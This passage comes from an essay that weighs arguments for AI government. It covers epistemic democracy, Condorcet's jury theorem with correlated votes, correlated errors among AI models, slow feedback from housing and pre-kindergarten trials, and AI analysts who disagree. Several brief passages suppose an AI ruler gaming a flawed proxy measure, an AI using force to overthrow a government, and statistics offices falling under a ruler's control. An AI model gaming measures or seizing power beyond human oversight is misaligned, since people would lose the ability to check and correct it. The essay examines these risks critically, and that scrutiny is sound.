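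Even where a correct answer exists, the evidence may not yet determine it. No one in 2026 can know how long people will live in 2060, because a cure or a pandemic could intervene. An AI that reasoned flawlessly from all the available evidence would therefore still get some forecasts wrong. Human forecasters have the same problem, so it limits how reliable any ruler could be.

The value part raises Bambrough's objection to Plato, that knowing how to steer doesn't settle where to go. A state claims the power to decide both where to go and how to get there. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff points out in Knight, Landemore and colleagues' *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (2016) that it decides whether to redistribute income at all, as well as how much tax each person owes.

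### Right answers and fair procedures

Epistemic democrats hold that some political decisions are better than others, and that democracy is valuable partly because it tends to find the better ones. Joshua Cohen gave the classic statement of this view in 1986. Schwartzberg (2015) recounts in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* that Cohen was answering William Riker, who had argued from social choice theory (the field of Arrow's theorem) that votes don't reveal a coherent popular will. Cohen's view has three elements. The first is a standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice, that doesn't depend on votes. The second is that people's votes express beliefs about which policies meet that standard, rather than personal preferences. The third is that people adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe. On this view, a man of 64 who would gain from keeping the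 pension age at 66 might still vote for 68 because he thinks it is fairer to his grandchildren.

The best argument for the view starts with how little the view assumes. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) uses "moral truth" in a minimal sense: if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Few people think that nothing is just or unjust, so few can deny that there are such truths. Estlund then asks why anyone holds elections if fairness is all that matters. A coin flip gives everyone an equal chance to affect the result, since no one has any, and it costs much less than a campaign. But hardly anyone would let a coin decide between 66 and 68. Estlund suggests that people want a vote because they expect voters to decide at least somewhat more intelligently than a coin flip would.

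Hélène Landemore, another epistemic democrat, is fairly relaxed about how to identify the right answers. She thinks people can test the factual part of a decision by trying the policy and seeing whether it works. She admits that moral questions are harder, but mentions the possibility of looking for norms on which nations are converging, such as the abolition of torture. However, nations could also converge by copying one another's mistakes.

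Proceduralists think correctness is the wrong test. In *Democracy Disfigured*, Nadia Urbinati argues that people have the vote to exercise their political freedom and to stay free while obeying the law, even when the results disappoint them. Urbinati and Maria Paula Saffon hold that democracy's purpose is equal liberty. As the philosopher Liveriero summarises their view, democratic processes are by their nature conducive to freedom, so nobody needs an external criterion to assess how well they achieve it. Urbinati told the roundtable that democracy offers the certainty that citizens can revise any decision, however good it is.

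Jeremy Waldron's version of the argument, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), allows that right answers may exist. People need a common policy but disagree about what it should be. Each side believes it is right, so "do what is right" can't settle the dispute, and a majority vote at least treats each person's opinion with equal respect. Schwartzberg draws on Waldron to propose that votes express judgements rather than mere preferences, but that a theory of democracy doesn't need a separate standard of correctness.

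Estlund's coin is a strong objection to anyone who cares only about equal chances. It works less well against Urbinati, because people who obey a coin aren't governing themselves. Michael Mosher, a political scientist in the roundtable's audience, objected to her more effectively that if revising decisions never improved them, people would just be making new decisions for the sake of it. Urbinati does accept that citizens search for something better, though she expects them always to disagree about how to measure it. She also calls a democratic decision unjust if it destroys the equal liberty that made it possible. A majority can fail to meet that standard, and a vote to hand permanent power to an AI would presumably fail it.

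Almost everyone in this debate believes that some decisions are better than others, which helps the case for AI rule. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything in digital form and rules by its own judgement about justice, without being bound by popular preferences. He argues that if the algocrat produced better results than democracy and wasn't biased or open to manipulation, people who value democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to delegate political decisions to it. A proceduralist's strongest reply is that even if there are right answers, finding them doesn't give anyone the authority to rule.

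### Disagreement without a mistake

Some political disagreements persist even though nobody has reasoned badly. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls lists causes of such disagreement, which he calls the burdens of judgment. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Their concepts are vague, so they disagree about hard cases. Their experience of life affects how they assess evidence and values. Different kinds of moral considerations may support each side, and no set of institutions can accommodate every value, so people have to choose among values they cherish.

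The pension debate probably involves all of these. A bricklayer and an accountant may accept the same forecasts and agree that both rest and solvency matter. The bricklayer, who has a bad back, thinks two more years of work are a heavy burden, while the accountant thinks they are a modest one. Rawls's point is that both can be reasonable, whether or not both are right, so sincerity and care won't necessarily bring them to agree.

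A capable AI could relieve some of these burdens. It could sort through conflicting evidence and tell the accountant what 67-year-old bricklayers say about their work. Perhaps much political disagreement would then disappear, though nobody knows how much, because people have never argued about pensions with all the facts. But the AI would still have to weigh rest against solvency, and more information wouldn't automatically give it the right weights.

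In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose a thoughtful citizen compares raising the pension age with raising contributions, and finds neither plan better. If the plans were equal, giving every pensioner ten euros more under the first would make it the better plan, but it doesn't seem to. So the plans aren't equal, yet they are still comparable, because a harsh enough version of either would be plainly worse than the other.

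Someone could reply that one plan is better but the citizen can't tell which, and that ten euros is too little to remove her doubt. In that case, an AI might find out which. If Chang is right, neither plan is better, and an AI that said one was would be mistaken. There is no accepted way to tell these cases apart, and the AI's confidence wouldn't show which one we face. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit to one and so help make it the right one for them. A country can do something similar when it decides to protect early retirement, but an AI has no advantage in accuracy there because there is no correct answer for it to find.

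An AI can still help with a question that has no single best answer, because many of the possible answers are bad. James Fishkin, who brings together random samples of citizens to deliberate about policy, told the roundtable that good deliberation would probably reach a conclusion "in the range of the plausible". In one of his projects, in Japan, citizens considered whether to reform pensions through privatisation or higher taxes, and favoured taxes. Fishkin thinks such a result has the further merit that the people can regard it as their own. An AI could rule out plans that would bankrupt the pension fund and leave citizens to choose among the rest.

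### What an AI would be tracking

Suppose an AI gives 68 as the just pension age. What it could have discovered depends on what moral facts are, if there are any.

Moral realists believe that an action can be wrong even if everyone approves of it. On this view, slavery was wrong even when most societies practised it. Realism is the most promising theory for AI rule, because a better reasoner might find moral facts that people have missed. But these discoveries would be hard to check. If engineers train an AI to agree with human moral judgements, it may learn our mistakes too. If it comes to disagree with us, we have no easy way of telling whether it has found a moral fact we missed or made a mistake.

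Constructivists think that the right principles are those people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they didn't know whether they would be bricklayers or accountants. An AI might be able to work out what people would agree to. But philosophers dispute the conditions, and different conditions could lead to different pension ages. Some constructivists may also insist on actual agreement, in which case the AI could predict the agreement but not replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a constructed standard can still be independent of a vote if society constructed it beforehand. If citizens construct the standard by voting, the AI has nothing to track until they have voted.

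Relativists hold that a moral claim is true only relative to some moral outlook. If they are right, an AI could report what follows from valuing rest after a life of work, or from valuing self-reliance. It couldn't say which outlook the law should adopt, because most countries contain several outlooks and no answer is true for everyone.

All three theories allow an AI to be right about pensions in some sense, but realists have particular trouble showing that it is reliable. Richard Beadon Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work*, compares the difficulty to an old problem with thermometers. Chemists need an accurate thermometer to measure the temperature of water, but they need to know the water's temperature to check the thermometer. Similarly, we would trust a political decision if we knew that the procedure behind it was reliable, but we need to know which decisions are correct to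 check the procedure. The argument, which Williams directs at epistemic democrats and says applies equally to those who favour rule by experts, also applies to rule by AI.

Chemists did learn to measure temperature. Philosophers of science generally think we should deal with such circles by checking instruments, theories and results against one another, and Williams recommends something like this for politics. We could test an AI's moral judgement on cases that almost everyone is sure about, such as slavery, and see whether its reasoning in those cases also supports what it says about pensions. This might give us some confidence, but it would be much weaker evidence than Waymo's crash record, because a system can learn to condemn slavery without learning anything about how to divide costs between generations.

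### Condorcet's theorem

Citizens know much less than an AI might, but there are many of them, and in 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why their number could matter. Suppose a group with an odd number of members votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their votes are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

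The theorem works because chance evens out in large numbers. Take 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time. On average 51 per cent of them vote correctly. If p is each voter's chance of being right and n is the number of voters, the standard deviation of that share, roughly its typical distance from the average, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.51 × 0.49 / 10,001) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point. The majority is wrong only when the share falls a whole point below its average, which is two standard deviations. Under the normal approximation, which treats the possible shares as a bell curve, that happens 2.3 per cent of the time. The voters are therefore right together 97.7 per cent of the time, and they beat a single adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time.

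That result is remarkable because each person alone does little better than a coin flip, and it relies heavily on their independence. Estlund stresses that this independence is statistical, meaning that learning Jane is right must not make it more likely that Joe is. Jane and Joe can fail this condition even if they have never met and vote in secret, for example because they have read the same misleading newspaper.

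Suppose the correlation between any two voters is ρ. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models acting as judges, gives the correction. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, grows by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when there are many voters. If Jane is right, Joe's chance of being right rises only from 51 per cent to about 51.5. But with 10,001 voters, that correlation multiplies the variance by 101, so the standard deviation becomes about ten times larger, or five points. The one-point lead is then only a fifth of a standard deviation, and the majority is right about 58 per cent of the time. About a hundred independent voters would do as well, and adding ten million voters with the same correlation would make almost no difference.

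| Voters | Each voter right | Correlation | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 51% | 0 | 58% |
| 10,001 | 51% | 0 | 97.7% |
| 10,001 | 51% | 0.01 | 58% |
| 10,001 | 55% | 0.01 | 84% |
| 10,001 | 49% | 0 | 2.3% |

In the last row, voters are slightly less likely than a coin flip to be right. The theorem then reverses, and a larger electorate is more likely to be wrong. Williams worries about "Trojan horses", selfish proposals that their backers present as just. In this example, a Trojan horse that moved two voters in every hundred from the right answer to the wrong one would cut the majority's reliability from 97.7 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

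Estlund thinks we can't assume that voters are better than a coin. When two parties always vote against each other on yes-or-no questions, they can't both be right more than half the time. And 50 per cent can be hard to beat. "Should we raise the pension age?" has two answers, but "no" covers four policies: keeping everything as it is, raising contributions, cutting pensions and borrowing. Someone who guessed which of the five policies, including raising the age, was best would be right a fifth of the time. Putting the same choice to her as a yes-or-no question doesn't guarantee that she will be right more than half the time.

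### Citizens against an AI, and an AI against its copies

The theorem therefore doesn't show that citizens would beat an AI. If the correlation between votes is 0.01, each voter has to be right about 58 per cent of the time for the majority to match the adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time. Real voters share newspapers, parties and schools, so the correlation may be much higher. In a more realistic version of the theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a huge electorate is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. If that evidence points the right way on 80 per cent of questions and the wrong way on the rest, the majority will be right about 80 per cent of the time.

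But the theorem doesn't show that an AI would beat citizens, either. Nobody has an answer key for questions of value, so nobody can establish that an AI gets, say, 95 per cent of them right. Large numbers of people can also help in ways other than voting. Estlund points out that Condorcet's voters never talk to one another, so they are unlike the guests at Aristotle's shared dinner, who each bring something different. The bricklayer knows what the work does to his back, and he can tell the accountant. He can also tell an AI, so this is as much a reason for an AI to consult people as for people to vote.

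Letting citizens consult the AI before they vote can make the majority less accurate, even if few of them copy its answer. Suppose that each of the 10,001 independent voters has a 5 per cent chance of copying the AI and otherwise votes as before. When the AI is wrong, a voter's chance of being right falls to 0.95 × 0.51, or about 48.5 per cent, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. When the AI is right, the majority is almost certain to be right. The majority therefore almost always agrees with the AI, and its chance of being right falls from 97.7 per cent to 95 per cent.

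This is an extreme case, because the other voters were so evenly split. If the electorate had started at 58 per cent, following the AI would have been a great improvement. In both cases, though, the vote stops being a check on the AI. For citizens to catch the AI's mistakes, many of them would have to decide without following it.

A government of many AIs has the same problem, but worse. If three advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time. Three identical copies of one adviser are right only 90 per cent of the time, and three million copies would do no better. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) includes a proof that perfectly correlated models gain nothing from voting. A Parliament of Angels whose members all ran the same model, with the same instructions and evidence, would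 be little more accurate than a single member.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. The best model got 90.5 per cent right, while a majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title. If "effective votes" has the meaning implied by the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges.

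*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to model how correlated errors affect committees of AIs. When errors depend on one another, even a very large committee still makes some of them. This is a reason not to count agreement among AIs as much extra evidence that they are right. The best single model may improve enough to make committees unnecessary.

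Shared errors about values would be harder to notice than shared errors about Colombian law. Estlund argued in Cato Unbound that educated people might share traits that distort their moral judgement, including some that no researcher has yet thought to control for. AI models learn from overlapping text, and a few companies train most of the leading ones. If they all undervalued physical rest, for example, their unanimous support for a pension age of 68 would look like strong evidence even though their judgements weren't independent.

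### The clearest cases

A middle position is that nobody can identify the just pension age, but some political answers are clear. Estlund lists six "primary bads": war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He chose them because they are enormously important, fairly varied and few enough to make a usable list, and because every reasonable person can agree that they matter. He admits that a war of self-defence or the collapse of a monstrous regime may be justified. Apart from such exceptions, a government that could have prevented one of these bads but let it happen has plainly failed.

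This is probably the best reply to anyone who says that politics has no right answers. It is also the most attractive case for AI rule. A ruler that reliably prevented famines and genocides would have done better than many human governments, whatever its policy on pensions.

Estlund uses the list of six to estimate how well a system decides in general, not to cover everything that matters. Racial apartheid isn't on it, although he calls it a disaster. He argues that a system that does far better than chance on these six probably does better than chance overall, when more important decisions are given more weight. A well-fed, peaceful country that jails people for their religion would avoid all six, and Estlund warns that a government could do this and still perform terribly by the whole truth about justice.

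The six primary bads are at issue in only a small share of political decisions. Legislatures spend most of their time on matters like pensions, schools and planning rules, where several of the options are tolerable and none would cause a catastrophe. The six account for much more of what is at stake in politics, because one genocide outweighs any number of badly drafted planning rules. Even so, people who agree that something is evil can disagree about how to respond. Everyone wants to stop an epidemic, but people disagree about how many months of schooling to give up for it. Some ways of preventing a primary bad are also impermissible. In Estlund's example, a government may not execute the hungry to avoid a famine.

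Where the goal really is common ground, a warning may be all that people need. If an AI shows that grain prices in a province have tripled while wages haven't moved, a government that wants to prevent famine already has its reason to act. A warning can also afford to be wrong fairly often. Suppose that acting on a false alarm costs F, that failing to act on a true one costs M, and that the probability of disaster is q. Acting is worthwhile when the expected loss from doing nothing, qM, exceeds the expected loss from acting needlessly, (1 − q)F, which means when

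q > F/(F + M)

If an unnecessary famine warning does a hundredth as much harm as a missed famine, the AI should warn whenever the probability of famine is above about 1 per cent. If the AI would instead respond by overthrowing the government, and doing so unnecessarily would be half as bad as the famine, it should wait until the probability is above 33 per cent. An AI that is accurate enough to give useful warnings may therefore be far too inaccurate to be trusted with force.

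Governments ignore warnings, and some commit the genocide themselves. This is a serious argument for letting an AI act as well as warn, but it supports narrow powers, such as releasing stored grain once prices pass a limit that a legislature has set in advance. Stopping a murderous government would take much more force. The case for a Night Watchman is strongest there, but even that wouldn't justify letting the AI run the rest of politics. If an AI warned parliament that the pension fund would be empty by 2041, the members would have to act, but they could still choose between a higher pension age, higher contributions and smaller pensions.

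## Ask how soon and how clearly mistakes show

Suppose there is a right pension age, an AI works out that it is 68, and parliament adopts it. Within a few years anyone can check whether the pension fund's balance has improved. It takes much longer to learn whether working until 68 shortened bricklayers' lives, and by then much else will have changed. Even if the AI was right, people deciding how much power to give it need a way to find that out, and so does the AI if it is to learn from its mistakes.

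### When experience teaches

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with human experts. Gary Klein admired the snap judgments of fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, yet they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. A nurse on a ward for newborns can meet both conditions, because infants show subtle signs of infection before the blood test comes back, and the result soon shows her whether she was right. Someone picking shares fails the first, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

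Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The work of court judges and intelligence analysts is close to governing. Confidence doesn't help to tell the groups apart. When Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he could predict how each would do, but figures from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless.

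Kahneman and Klein also argue that long-range political forecasting is impossible, partly because Philip Tetlock found that experts did it no better than people who read newspapers. That seems too strong. Experts would also fail consistently if predictive cues existed but were too faint for people to use, and an AI might pick them up. Kahneman and Klein describe Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 comparisons between clinicians and simple statistical formulas, in which the formulas won almost every time despite using only part of the clinicians' information. Formulas apply weak cues more consistently than people do, so an AI could well beat ministers at a task where nobody does very well. But Meehl could discover the formulas' advantage only because someone had recorded who reoffended and which students passed.

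Misleading feedback is worse than slow feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives people accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) relates his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting, where a meteorologist who predicts rain soon finds out whether the prediction was right. His best example of a wicked one is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease himself, and the new cases seemed to confirm his predictions.

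Governments can make the same mistake. If a transport ministry expects a town to decline and closes its railway station, the town may well decline as a result, and the ministry's forecasters will seem to have been right. An AI that both made the forecast and decided to close the station would be in the same position as the doctor.

In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) finds a later version of Hogarth's distinction useful for engineering. This version separates the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. Learning goes well when the two match. An AI ruler would have learned about government from records of people governing one another, but it would apply the lessons to a world it governed itself. Many of the lessons might carry over, but the records couldn't show which.

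### How long one experiment took

The Moving to Opportunity experiment is a good test of how quickly a government can learn, because the researchers had nearly every advantage. Between 1994 and 1998 the US housing department, HUD, enrolled 4,604 poor families with children in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. They lived in public or subsidised housing in neighbourhoods where at least 40 per cent of people were poor. A lottery put them into three groups, as in a randomised medical trial. Families in the experimental group got a voucher towards private rent and help with finding a home. For the first year they could use the voucher only where the poverty rate was below 10 per cent. A second group got ordinary vouchers they could use anywhere. The control group got no voucher but could stay in public housing.

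The results after four to seven years disappointed many researchers and officials, according to HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation* (2011). Adults in the experimental group felt safer and had better mental health, but they were no more likely to work. The children did no better on tests, and the boys took more risks. After 10 to 15 years the adults had less diabetes and extreme obesity, but they still earned no more. Anyone judging the vouchers by their effect on incomes could reasonably have called them a failure.

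Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, used tax records to follow up on the families, and looked separately at the children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery. These children were eight years old on average. In their mid-twenties, those in the experimental group earned $1,624 a year more than those in the control group. Only about half of the families in the experimental group had used the voucher, so this average understates the effect on the children who moved. Adjusted for this, their gain was $3,477, or 31 per cent of the control group's average of $11,270. The younger children were also more likely to go to college. Those who had been teenagers gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because moving cut them off from their friends.

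The earlier evaluators hadn't blundered. Chetty and colleagues showed this by repeating their own analysis under the limits that earlier researchers had worked with:

| Children included | When they measured earnings | Experimental group minus control, per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at the lottery | Age 24 or over, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |
| All children | Age 24 or over, 2008–2012 | +$303 | $578 |
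| Under 13 at the lottery | Age 24 or over, 2008 only | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
| Under 13 at the lottery | Ages 16 to 21 | −$31 | $230 |

An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, so only the top row counts as a finding. Pooling all the children hid the gain, because the teenagers' results cancelled much of it. In 2008 the gain was visible but was based on only 552 observations. At 16 to 21 no difference was visible, because it appeared only when the children had finished their education and started work.

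The researchers had predicted a larger effect on younger children from a separate study of more than five million families, so they probably didn't find it just by dividing up the lottery families until something turned up. They also reshuffled the lottery results at random 5,000 times, and fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles produced a subgroup with results as strong. A bigger programme has since shown a similar pattern. Under HOPE VI, the federal government spent about $17 billion replacing run-down estates with mixed-income housing. Adults' earnings barely changed, but children who grew up in the new housing earned about 16 per cent more as adults, according to Business Report's *Study: Mixed-income housing pays off, just not right away*. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that more of the children went to college and fewer of the boys went to prison.

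The researchers had a lottery, one well-defined change, and an outcome that the tax authorities record for almost everybody, but the finding about young children still came 22 years after the first vouchers. A government that reviewed its programmes every five years could have cancelled this one at any of four reviews before then.

### Early gains that turned into losses

Patience with policies that look disappointing isn't always justified, because results can also get worse over time. This happened with Tennessee's free pre-kindergarten classes for four-year-olds from poor families. In 2009 and 2010, many sites had more applicants than places and admitted children by lottery. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, tracked 2,990 of the applicants from 79 sites. In a subgroup tested at the end of the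 pre-kindergarten year, the children who had attended were clearly ahead, especially in literacy. A year later, most of the lead had gone. In third grade, at about nine years old, the children who had won places did worse than the others in maths and science. By sixth grade the gap had widened, and they were behind in reading as well. They had also broken more school rules. Among those who attended, 11.7 per cent were in special education in sixth grade, compared with 8.4 per cent of those who didn't.

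Tennessee's programme met nine of the ten quality standards that a national research institute then recommended. Its end-of-year gains also put it among the best state programmes that researchers had assessed in that way, but those gains turned out to be misleading. Durkin and colleagues say that theirs is the only randomised trial of a statewide programme, so nobody knows how many of the others would look as bad after seven years. The result also depends on what the children who didn't attend were doing instead. In the subgroup, 63 per cent of them were at home with a parent, relative or other carer.

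Even the sixth-grade results may not be final, because test scores are a proxy for how the children's lives will go. A study comparing siblings who did and didn't attend Head Start, the federal preschool programme, found benefits in adulthood although the test gains had faded. A later analysis that added more recent children found mostly harm. The Tennessee researchers kept collecting data through high school under a grant that ended in June 2025, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19*. The children are now about 21. At that age, the young movers in the housing experiment weren't yet earning more than the control group, so the Tennessee programme's effect on earnings may not be clear before 2030.

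A ruler that judged each programme by its first results on earnings and test scores would have dropped the housing vouchers and kept the pre-kindergarten. The early results understated the benefits of the vouchers and overstated those of the pre-kindergarten, so no simple correction would have fixed both.

### The same data and different answers

Waiting produces more data, but researchers may still disagree about what the data show. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same survey data from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The teams' results ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, such as which countries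 to include and which statistical model to use, but those decisions explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the results.

The hypothesis was probably part of the trouble, because "support for social policies" could mean support for pensions, job creation or health care. But political questions are often this vague. A citizen who asked whether immigration was undermining the welfare state could have got any answer, depending on which competent team she asked, and nobody could have shown her which team had made a mistake.

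AI analysts can also disagree about the same data, even though they don't get tired or have careers to protect. In 2026 several groups of researchers tried similar exercises with them, using other data. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about a decade of trading in an American stock fund. The agents disagreed much as human teams do, though over a narrower range. Unlike in Breznau's study, the researchers could often find the reasons. On whether trading volume had grown, for example, 95 per cent of the variation came from the choice between counting dollars and counting shares. Both are sensible measures, and they give different answers when the share price changes.

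Gao and Xiao then had other AIs review the reports, but the reviews barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports removed most of it, but largely because the agents copied those reports. Besides sharing errors, AI advisers might agree only because they have read one another's work.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) also varied the instructions in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They ran AI analysts nearly 5,000 times on three datasets and had another AI throw out the invalid analyses. The remaining 3,303 still reached opposite conclusions. Telling analysts that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But analysts told to look for support were much more likely to judge the hypothesis supported than those told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The largest gap was on data from a randomised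 trial, so random assignment doesn't remove the problem. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that AI analysts can reach different results even with identical settings.

More hopefully, the 150-agent experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study it imitated used 343 researchers and about 27 years of labour. An AI government could publish every defensible analysis of each policy, which no finance ministry does. Gao and Xiao built a system along these lines and tried it on ten published studies. In two of them, the main result was not statistically significant in any analysis the system rated valid. Citizens would learn a lot from such a check on their government's claims. They would also want someone other than the government to decide which analyses were valid, because on this evidence whoever writes the instructions has considerable influence over the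 result.

### Three hundred years without a catastrophe

Researchers could repeat the housing experiment, but nobody would repeat a famine or a war to better estimate how often a ruler causes them. The evidence has to come from observing years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence that national catastrophes happen less than once a century requires about 300 comparable country-years without one. Under a single world ruler, every country would be exposed to the same flaws, so all of them together would count as only one country-year each year, and reaching that confidence would take about three centuries.

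Shorter records prove very little. By the same rule, ten years without a catastrophe would exclude only a ruler that causes one more often than about every three years. A ruler that causes one every 25 years on average would still have a 66 per cent chance (0.96¹⁰) of avoiding one in its first decade.

The 300 years is also the best case. If one catastrophe occurred, reaching the same confidence would take about 475 years in total. If a disastrous decision takes 30 years to show, we can learn almost nothing from the most recent 30 years of the record. As with Waymo's cars, each substantially new version of the AI would also make the older record weaker evidence.

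People who accepted less confidence could finish the test within a long lifetime, since a ruler that caused a catastrophe once a century on average would have an even chance of getting through 69 years without one. Using separately built AIs in many countries would also shorten the wait, as long as their failures were independent. Supporters of AI government who care about evidence therefore have a reason to prefer many AI governments to one.

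### Ways of finding out sooner

Nobody would rely on a clean record alone. Researchers have several ways to learn about slow outcomes before they occur, and an AI could probably use all of them better than people do.

One is to use proxy measures well. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out a careful method in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Take an older group of people for whom both the early results S and the final outcome Y are known, and work out the average final outcome for each pattern of early results:

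h(s) = E[Y | S = s]

Researchers then run the new experiment and calculate h for each person from their early results. The predicted long-term effect is the average h in the treated group minus the average in the control group. In a Californian job-training programme, employment rates from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

The method works if the policy affects the final outcome only through the early results, and if the old relationship between the two still holds. When those conditions fail, the predictions can be badly wrong. In the housing experiment, an index made from test scores and teenage earnings would have predicted almost no effect, because the vouchers had changed neither. In Tennessee, an index made from scores at the start of kindergarten would have predicted a benefit, since children who start school ahead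 usually stay ahead. Researchers could build better indexes now, but only because someone waited for the long-term results. No earlier civilisation has lived under AI rule, so there are no such results to build an index from.

A proxy that predicts well can also stop doing so once people try to raise it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Pupils with high test scores tend to earn more later because the scores reflect what they understand. A school that drills its pupils on past papers can raise the scores without adding much understanding, so the extra marks don't bring extra earnings. Doctors used to give heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of them with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients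 on the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

A more capable ruler can make this worse. Suppose one possible policy in a thousand raises the proxy enormously while doing harm. An official who compares ten policies has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one like this. An AI that compares ten thousand will find about ten, and it will choose one of them because they score highest. A thorough search for whatever does best on a flawed measure is enough to produce this result, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

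The usual defence is to keep some measures that the ruler isn't trying to improve, and to have someone independent collect them. That should help, but it requires the statistics office to stay out of the ruler's control, which is hard to guarantee once people have handed over power.

Pilots avoid some of these problems because they try the real policy on real people. But Tennessee ran a pilot for nearly ten years before it expanded its programme in 2005, and still didn't foresee the results. A pilot has to run for twelve years to show a twelve-year effect. Some effects also appear only at full scale. A few million families moving to richer neighbourhoods would change those neighbourhoods much more than the few thousand in a pilot would. Piloting AI government is harder still. A city that let an AI run it for a decade would learn a lot about bus timetables and perhaps schools, but a national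 government could dismiss the AI throughout the pilot. The city would therefore have tested how the AI governs when people can remove it, which is good evidence for more delegation but much weaker evidence about what the AI would do with final authority.

Simulation avoids these delays because a computer can simulate a century of policy overnight. We trust simulated weather because forecasters can compare it with the real weather every day. A simulated society mostly lacks that check, and its results depend on what its builders already believe. One built in 2008 from the early findings of the housing experiment would presumably have shown no gains for young children. Researchers could test a simulator by giving it only what people knew in 2000 and checking whether it predicts the results of 2016. It is hard, though, to make sure that the answers aren't already in the AI's training data. In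 trial runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. A simulator that passed many such tests without already having the answers would deserve trust about policies similar to those in the tests.

Governments can also compare regions that have adopted different policies. Durkin and colleagues describe several such comparisons for pre-kindergarten. One across counties in North Carolina found that spending on pre-kindergarten raised third-grade scores, but studies across states had mixed results that changed with the statistical model. These effects are hard to isolate because a state that expands pre-kindergarten is often changing its schools in other ways at the same time. A world government run by an AI could avoid this problem by assigning policies to regions by lottery, on a scale that no human government has attempted, and after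 a few decades it might know far more than we do about what works. But the lotteries would only compare the AI's policies with one another, so finding out whether people would do better under a different ruler would require some regions that the AI didn't rule.

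## Weigh the tests of AI on political and policy tasks

No AI has governed a region yet, so nobody can compare an AI-governed region with its neighbours. Researchers have instead tested AI on parts of governing, such as forecasting events, predicting what a policy will do, designing rules for sharing money and giving moral advice. These tests are the closest thing to evidence for premise 4, that AI governs, or will govern, better than people do.

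### Forecasting events

A budget depends on forecasts of growth, and a defence plan on forecasts of war. Forecasting is also one of the few political skills that anyone can score, because the event either happens or it doesn't. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and y is 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

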